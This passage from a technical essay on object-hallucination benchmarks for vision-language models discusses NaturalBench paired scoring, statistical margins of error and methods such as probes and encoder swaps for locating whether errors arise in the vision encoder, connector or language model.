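Qwen3-VL-32B scores higher than the 4B version on the originals alone, but if the first and last columns cover the same photographs, its paired score is lower, at 61% to 65% compared with 66% to 73%. The columns for blacked-out objects are less suitable for pairing, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove is still evidence of a glove. "Yes" can also be the correct answer after the edit if the picture still shows a second glove.

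*NaturalBench* (2024) extends paired scoring to groups of four answers. Each group has two similar photographs and two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the photographs. The builders looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP-type models and BLIP-2 matched wrongly. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions, and the builders kept a question only if two annotators agreed on the answers. The 7,600 English questions also cover attributes, relations and counting, so the benchmark doesn't only test whether an object is present. It is also a poor way to rank encoders, because CLIP was used to select the photographs.

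The table gives the original results, with two models from 2025 that the builders added later.

| | Single answers | Both photographs right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

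If LLaVA's errors on the two photographs were independent, it would get both right about 0.689² = 47.5% of the time. Its actual score was eight points lower because it often gave the same answer for both photographs. For o3 the gap was less than one point, so repeated answers account for much less of its remaining error.

*NaturalBench* also includes scores computed with a separate threshold for each pair, which forces the model to give different answers to the two photographs. This raised LLaVA's score for getting both photographs right from 38.6% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%. A user could not obtain these scores, because they rely on knowing that the two answers differ. Guessing would also score 50% under this method. But the scores show that the models usually ranked the two photographs in the right order, even when they gave both the same answer. For presence questions,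 this ordering score is worth reporting next to the paired score.

Newer open models also lose points when credit requires consistent answers. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on *NaturalBench*. InternVL3-8B scored 79.8% on single answers and 62.9% on a joint measure, which combines the model's probabilities for a matching picture-question pair and a mismatched one. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and 57.1%. The joint measure differs from getting all four answers right, so these figures can't be added to the last column of the table. No *NaturalBench* results seem to have been published for the leading closed models of late 2026.

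### How large the margins of error are

For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 200 hard positives has a margin of error of 6.9 points. If two models each score about 50% on different sets of 200, the margin for the difference between them is 9.8 points. A robustness drop is also a difference between scores on two sets, so its margin is similarly wide. Halving a margin takes four times as many photographs.

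Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. Suppose that, of 200 photographs, encoder A alone is right on 30 and encoder B alone is right on 14. A leads by 16 photographs, or 8 points, which is more than the margin of error of 6.4 points. If the encoders had been tested on separate sets of photographs, the same lead could be due to chance.

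These formulas assume independent questions, but POPE has six questions for each of its 500 photographs. A dark or cluttered photograph can cause several errors at once. If the correlation between answers about the same photograph is ρ and each photograph has k questions, then

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, POPE's 3,000 questions are worth only 1,500 independent ones.

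Resampling by image accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. A program draws 500 photographs at random from the 500, allowing repeats, keeps all the questions for each one drawn, and recalculates the score. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Shi and colleagues used 4,000 rounds. For composite floor plans, they resampled the source drawings because several composites could share one. In a paired test, the program should draw whole pairs, and when comparing two models, it should use the same draws for both.

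Testing many models also raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Among 20 comparisons between equally good models, one will on average appear significant at the 5% level. For one set of comparisons, Shi and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. None of these margins accounts for wrong labels. When RePOPE corrected the labels in POPE, one model fell from first to tenth place.

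### What a balanced test leaves out

Most of these tests have equal numbers of photographs with and without the object, but in ordinary use the object may be rare. Suppose someone uses a model with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 15% to search 10,000 photographs for computer mice.

| | 5,000 photographs have a mouse | 200 photographs have a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes answers | 3,750 | 150 |
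| False yes answers | 750 | 1,470 |
| Precision | 83% | 9% |
| F1 | 79% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |

With q for the share of photographs that contain the object, the general formula is

precision = q × recall / (q × recall + (1 − q) × false positive rate)

When only 2% of the photographs have a mouse, more than nine out of ten "yes" answers are wrong. Accuracy still goes up, and a model that always answered "no" would reach 98%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.5% for half of the "yes" answers to be right.

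The 9% precision would be too pessimistic if the 15% false positive rate came from hard negatives, because most photographs without a mouse don't show a desk with a keyboard. If 5% of the photographs without a mouse are hard negatives, with a false positive rate of 15%, and the rest have a rate of 1%, the overall rate is 1.7% and precision is about 47%. To predict precision in use, a tester therefore needs a random sample of users' photographs to estimate how many contain the object and how many of the rest are hard negatives.

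## Telling an encoder failure from a language-model failure

When a vision-language model misses a half-covered mouse, or reports one on a desk that has none, the error can arise in the vision encoder, the connector that converts the encoder's output, or the language model. Most benchmarks record only the final answer, which isn't enough to identify which part failed. Four tests can narrow down the source. They work best when they all use the same photographs, in matched pairs with and without the mouse.

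### Text similarity on the pooled embedding

This test needs no training and no language model. The tester computes the cosine similarity between each photograph's pooled embedding and the vector for "a photo of a computer mouse", then calculates the area under the ROC curve or applies a threshold set using other photographs.

If the desks with a half-covered mouse nearly always score higher than the same desks without one, the pooled embedding contains information about the mouse. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the text encoder may represent "computer mouse" badly, a different wording may work better, or the keyboard may dominate the pooled embedding. The test also doesn't work for encoders trained without text, such as DINOv2. Most vision-language models pass the patch tokens to the language model, so information about the mouse may still reach it even if the pooled embedding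 loses that information.

MIOH's images are unsuitable for testing CLIP this way, because Min and colleagues selected some of them with the same similarity.

### A linear probe on the pooled embedding

A linear probe replaces the text with labelled examples. For a pooled embedding v, it calculates

probability of a mouse = σ(w · v + b)

where w holds one learned weight for each number in v, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The tester extracts the embeddings once, trains w and b on labelled photographs, sets the threshold on a second group, and scores the probe on a third. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

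If the probe succeeds where text similarity failed, the embedding contains the information and the comparison with text was the problem. This conclusion requires scoring the probe on new photographs, because with 1,024 numbers per embedding, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 photographs perfectly. The probe can also learn to detect keyboards instead of mice if most of the training photographs with a mouse also show a keyboard, so the training set needs as many desks without a mouse as with one.

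A failure on hard cases can also come from the probe's training. In the tests of typicality gaps, retraining only the probe on DINOv3 removed about three quarters of the gap.

### A probe on the patch tokens

For small objects, it matters how the probe combines the patch tokens. Averaging them is simple but dilutes the object. If a mouse changes k of N tokens by an average of Δ, the mean changes by only

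kΔ/N

For a mouse that covers two of 256 patches, that is 0.8% of Δ. (Self-attention may spread some of the information to other tokens, which would make the change larger.) A better choice is to score each token t separately and keep the highest score:

score = max over i of (w · tᵢ + b)

The tester can use object masks to label which tokens lie on a mouse, train w and b on those labels, and then score whole photographs. The tester also has to set the threshold for whole photographs, because if each of 256 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 23% of the photographs without a mouse would produce at least one.

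If the probe succeeds, the encoder's output contains the information in a form that even a simple classifier can use. The information may still be there when the probe fails. It may be spread over several tokens, or a language model may be able to extract it in a more complicated way. A larger probe could check for this, but a large enough network can learn to recognise mice from the raw pixels, so its success would be weak evidence about the encoder. It is best to compare encoders with the same small probe.

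Running the probe again on the connector's output helps to find out whether the information was lost there.

### Exchanging encoders under one language model

The fourth test measures what a language model can do with each encoder's output:

1. Freeze encoder A, attach it to a language model through a new connector, and train the connector and language model on a fixed set of examples.
2. Do the same with encoder B, starting from the same language model and keeping the training data, image size and number of tokens the same.
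3. Ask both systems the same presence questions.
4. Repeat with different random seeds and at least one other language model.

A consistent difference between the two systems comes from the encoders or from how well they suit the connector and training recipe. The test cannot identify the cause of errors that both systems make, because the encoders may share a weakness or the language model may have caused the errors.

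The next table combines the probe results with the system's answers. It applies when the language model receives the patch tokens and all three tests use matched pairs.

| Pooled probe | Patch-token probe | Full system | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The encoder, or too small an input image |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Pooling loses the object, but the system's error comes from the connector or language model |
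| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The connector or language model |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The probes are too simple |

### POPEv2 and the masked dog

Li and colleagues used probes to argue that the language model's output layer causes many false positives. This layer is the model's last step and converts an internal vector into a score for each possible next word.

The POPEv2 benchmark has 500 photographs from COCO's training set, each with a copy in which a black rectangle covers one object's bounding box. The objects fill 5% to 25% of the image, and annotators checked that none remained visible. The true negative rate is the share of masked copies for which a model correctly answers no when asked whether the object is present.

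| Model | Recall on originals | True negative rate on masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-MoF-13B | 89.8% | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% | 65.8% |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4% | 64.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
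| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024. With 500 copies, each true negative rate has a standard error of about two points or less. Larger models did no better in general, and in the Qwen2-VL family the true negative rate fell by 30 points from the smallest model to the largest. The MoF version of LLaVA combines two kinds of vision encoder, but its true negative rate was only 1.8 points higher than the ordinary 13B model's, and its recall was 4.6 points lower.

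For the probing experiment, Li and colleagues used one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one class, dogs. They took 7,000 photographs, half of them with a dog, and split them 7 to 1 into training and validation sets. They trained separate linear probes on the encoder's output, on the connector's output, and on the vectors for the image and the text in layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model. Each probe classified the average of its input vectors. The test set was 177 photographs in which a black box covered the dog.

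The probes generally scored above 95%. For probes of the image vectors inside the language model, accuracy fell with depth from 100% to 94.92%, and the weakest wrongly reported a dog in 9 of the 177 photographs. The model's own answers were right for 80.79% of the photographs, and it wrongly reported a dog in the other 34. Li and colleagues conclude that the internal vectors contain the right information but the output layer fails to use it.

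They then trained only the output layer, about 2% of the model's parameters, to make the model's own false descriptions less likely. LLaVA-1.5-7B's true negative rate rose from 49.0% to 84.2%. Its recall, calculated from the published yes-rate, fell from 95.4% to 82.0%, but its accuracy still rose from 72.2% to 83.1%. The encoder had not changed, so its output must already have supported the extra correct answers. This is good evidence that the encoder was not the only problem.

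Much of the improvement came from a weaker bias toward answering yes. By the signal detection formulas in the previous section, d′ rose only from 1.66 to 1.92, while c went from −0.86 to 0.04. If the formulas' assumptions hold, setting the original model's threshold optimally would have raised accuracy to about 80% without any training. So the bias can be corrected at the output layer, but it may have started elsewhere.

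### What the masked dog leaves open

Every photograph in the probe's test set had a black box where the dog had been, so a probe that output "no" for any photograph with a black box would have scored 100%. The test lacked a control set of photographs in which the dog is visible and a box of the same size covers something else. The language model may also treat the box as a sign that something is hidden. If the box is at the end of a lead, "yes" is a reasonable guess about whether a dog is behind it, even if it is the wrong answer to the question.

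The probes' task was also easier than the model's. They were trained on thousands of photographs labelled for dogs and had to make only that one decision, whereas the model's output layer has to produce every word the model uses.

It is also unclear whether the output layer is at fault. The output layer receives only the last token's vector, whereas the probes used an average over many tokens. The information could therefore be present in the image vectors but never reach the last token. This is less likely because Li and colleagues found that the text probes did better than the image probes in the deeper layers. A probe on the last token alone would show whether the information reaches it.

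In another of their examples, the model was describing a photograph with a remote control, a bed and a person, and it gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop" than to other absent objects. This is clear evidence of an association, but the output scores depend on every earlier step, including the encoder.

Finally, a masked dog is much easier for an encoder than a small mouse. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides an image into 576 patches, and the masked objects covered roughly 29 to 144 of them. The 32-pixel mouse from the section on small objects would cover fewer than three, so averaging might lose the difference it makes even if it preserves the difference a dog makes. POPEv2 may also measure memory of particular photographs, since LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 on photographs from COCO's validation set that were prepared in the same way.

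### Evidence for faults in the encoder

Some failures cannot come from a question-answering language model because the test does not use one. In text-similarity tests, CLIP's pooled embedding has favoured large objects and those near the centre of the image, though CLIP's text encoder may contribute to this bias.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, trace hallucinations in complete vision-language models to the encoder. They gave LLaVA-1.5 images of random noise and asked it questions from POPE's random-sampling setting. The model often answered yes, most often for objects such as cars, chairs and tables. They argue that these objects dominate the encoder's training data, so the encoder produces traces of them whatever the input.

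The language model could explain the pattern of yes answers equally well, because cars, chairs and tables are also common in the text and instruction data it was trained on. To tell whether the encoder or the language model is responsible, a tester could pair the same language model with a different encoder and check whether the objects that get yes answers change. Comparing the noise images' CLIP vectors with those of the words "car" and "zebra" would also help, because that comparison doesn't involve the language model.

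Huang and colleagues also found that hallucinations were more common for images in which one patch token was much larger than the average. This is only a correlation, and those images may be harder for other reasons. In another test, small, deliberately designed changes to the pixels sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE. They describe using only CLIP's image and text encoders to design such changes, which reduce the similarity between an image and its caption. If they used the same procedure in this test, the changes were designed without the language model, so the lower score is good evidence that errors in the encoder carry through to the answers. But ordinary photographs don't contain such changes, and the result doesn't show how many everyday errors start in the encoder.

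Two of the three steps in their remedy also act on the encoder's output. One gives more weight to patch tokens that match a caption of the image, and the other subtracts the average output for 32 noise images. The third step adjusts the language model's word probabilities. Together, they reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 48.8% to 36.6%. Even if the subtraction alone had caused this drop, the encoder might not be at fault, because changing the input to a biased language model can also change its answers.

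### What a single pair of encoders can support

MIOH includes two versions of the vision-language model Mantis, one with CLIP and one with SigLIP. Both use the language model Llama 3. The table gives their accuracy on existence questions.

| Questions | Mantis with CLIP | Mantis with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Hard positives | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Hard negatives | 57.0% | 45.0% |
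| More images | 18.7% | 24.7% |

At first sight, CLIP is better at ruling out absent objects, and SigLIP is better at finding objects that are present but hard to detect. The 12-point difference on hard negatives is probably not due to chance, since its standard error is about five points with about 200 questions. The 5.9-point difference on hard positives could be due to chance.

The first result is surprising, because MIOH's CLIP filters should have put the CLIP version at a disadvantage on hard negatives too.

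Still, a preference for certain answers could produce the same pattern. A version that more readily chooses "none of the above" will tend to do well when objects are absent and badly when they are present. MIOH's multiple-choice scores cannot separate this preference from better perception. Mantis also has only one version for each encoder, and retraining the same system with a different random seed might change the scores by several points. The two encoders may also supply different numbers of tokens.

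The difference on hard negatives doesn't extend to MIOH's other tasks. The CLIP version scored 25.9% on counting questions and 25.2% on position questions, compared with 25.0% and 22.8% for the SigLIP version. On attribute questions, the SigLIP version was ahead, at 29.2% to 24.6%.

In DASH, the Prismatic model with CLIP gave more false positives than the one with SigLIP, which is the opposite of the Mantis result. The Mantis pair is still evidence that two systems built on the same language model can differ substantially on hard negatives when their encoders differ, but it isn't enough to rank CLIP and SigLIP.

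### Many encoders under several language models

In an October 2026 comparison, Yang and colleagues paired each of 70 frozen encoders with each of three small language models (1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters), producing 210 systems. They first trained only the connector on 558,000 examples, then trained the connector and language model together on 665,000. The table shows POPE scores for five of the encoders.

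| Encoder | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 ViT-G/16, 384 pixels | 91.8 | 84.7 | 64.3 |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-G/14, 378 pixels | 84.4 | 88.8 | 84.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 85.2 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 67.4 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 83.1 | 71.6 | 69.7 |

SigLIP 2 scores 6.6 points higher than CLIP with Qwen3 but 4.5 points lower with Qwen2.5. A study that used only one of these language models would have reported a clear winner, but the choice of language model would have determined which encoder won.

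The SmolLM2 column probably reflects a strong bias toward answering yes. At least eight of the 210 systems have a POPE score of exactly 66.28, despite using very different encoders. A model that always answers yes would get this score if POPE is reported as F1 and slightly under half the objects are present. Most of the eight use SmolLM2, including one whose encoder, a 512-pixel SigLIP 2, scored 87.6 when paired with Qwen3. A low score from a complete system is therefore weak evidence against its encoder. An encoder's best score with any language model is more informative, because it gives a rough minimum for the performance its output can support.

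The choice of encoder also has a large effect on scores. With Qwen3 as the language model, POPE scores ranged from 66.3 to 91.8 across the 70 encoders. But Yang and colleagues ran each encoder at its own input size, so some of this range comes from differences in resolution and the number of tokens.

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, controlled these factors more strictly. They connected 15 frozen encoders to one language model, Vicuna-7B. All the encoders had trained on the same ImageNet photographs, received 224-pixel images and produced 196 tokens. The training examples, their order and the random seed were also the same. The table gives POPE scores and an average localisation score. Localisation is the task of finding the object that a phrase describes.

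| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | POPE | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.8% | 77.8 | 17.8 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 75.9 | 13.9 |
| MaxViT-L | 84.9% | 76.5 | 10.8 |
| MambaVision-T2 | 82.7% | 69.6 | 21.6 |
| MambaVision-L2 | 85.3% | 74.2 | 31.2 |
| VMamba-S | 83.6% | 82.2 | 39.2 |

Across all 15, POPE scores ranged from 69.6 to 82.2 and localisation scores from 10.8 to 39.2. Everything outside the encoder started out the same, so these results are better evidence of an encoder effect than the Mantis pair is. VMamba, which scans the grid of patches in several directions instead of using self-attention, did best on both. Higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably raise these scores. MaxViT-L, for example, was more accurate than VMamba-S but scored lower on POPE and far lower on localisation. ImageNet accuracy, which depends on giving one name to a whole image, is therefore a poor guide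 to what a language model can extract from the tokens.

Even this design can't always separate the encoder from its connection to the language model. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla also tested encoders that had been trained further on object detection, with larger images. The small, medium and large versions of VMamba then scored 14.9, 47.9 and 15.0 on localisation. The medium version is unlikely to be the only one that can locate objects. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla found that such collapses can depend on the shape and size of the input and on the connector, and that adjustments could repair them. If an encoder does much worse than closely related ones, researchers should therefore check the connection before blaming the encoder. The study also used a fixed seed and only one training run per encoder, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

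### Separating the abilities a question needs

A system can also fail a question that needs several abilities because it is weak in only one of them. *AVA-Bench* (Chowdhury, Mai and colleagues, 2025) separates 14 abilities that visual questions require, including object recognition, localisation, counting, spatial reasoning and reading text. Each of its 218,000 image-question pairs, drawn from 26 datasets, is meant to test one ability. For object recognition, for example, a red box marks the object so that the system does not have to find it.

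They kept nine encoders frozen under a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. For each ability, they trained the connector and a small set of added weights in the language model on examples like those in the test. This makes it less likely that a system fails because its language model has never met that kind of question. Four of the nine encoders show how the abilities can differ:

| Encoder | Object recognition | Localisation (overlap score, at most 1) | Reading text |
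|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.2% | 0.67 | 81.2% |
| DINOv2 | 86.3% | 0.66 | 10.0% |
| CLIP | 85.0% | 0.58 | 60.4% |
| SAM | 76.7% | 0.52 | 9.8% |

Seven of the nine encoders scored between 83% and 88% on object recognition. They differed more in localisation. The differences were small for objects covering 30% to 50% of the image but grew as the objects shrank. Failures on small objects may therefore come from not finding them rather than not recognising them once found. The spatial reasoning experiment supports this. When coloured boxes marked both objects, seven encoders scored at least 99% on questions about the objects' relative position. Without the boxes, the scores varied more and roughly followed localisation ability.

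Chowdhury and colleagues also used a linear probe to look for information lost in the connector. The probe had to identify fine-grained classes, such as bird species, from DINOv2's output, using the highest value of each feature across the patch tokens. It scored 66.3% before the connector and 25.67% after it. The researchers suggest that the connector often damages important visual information.

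The complete system with DINOv2 still scored 85.5% on fine-grained recognition, higher than the probe scored before or after the connector. The two results are not directly comparable because the system had trained for this ability and chose from a list of names. But the connector can't have destroyed as much information as the probe's drop suggests, at least after that training. It may have rearranged the information into a form that suits the language model but not a linear classifier.

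They also found that replacing the small language model with a 7-billion-parameter one produced a similar ranking of encoders. This seems to conflict with the reversals in Yang and colleagues' results. Training the language model separately for each ability may explain the difference, since it would reduce general biases such as always answering yes.

AVA-Bench has no questions about absent objects, so it does not measure false positives on hard negatives. A builder could add such questions as another ability by training each system on equal numbers of photographs of desks with and without a mouse, and testing it on photographs of new desks. If an encoder still led to many false positives, the builder could run the patch-token probe on it with the same photographs.
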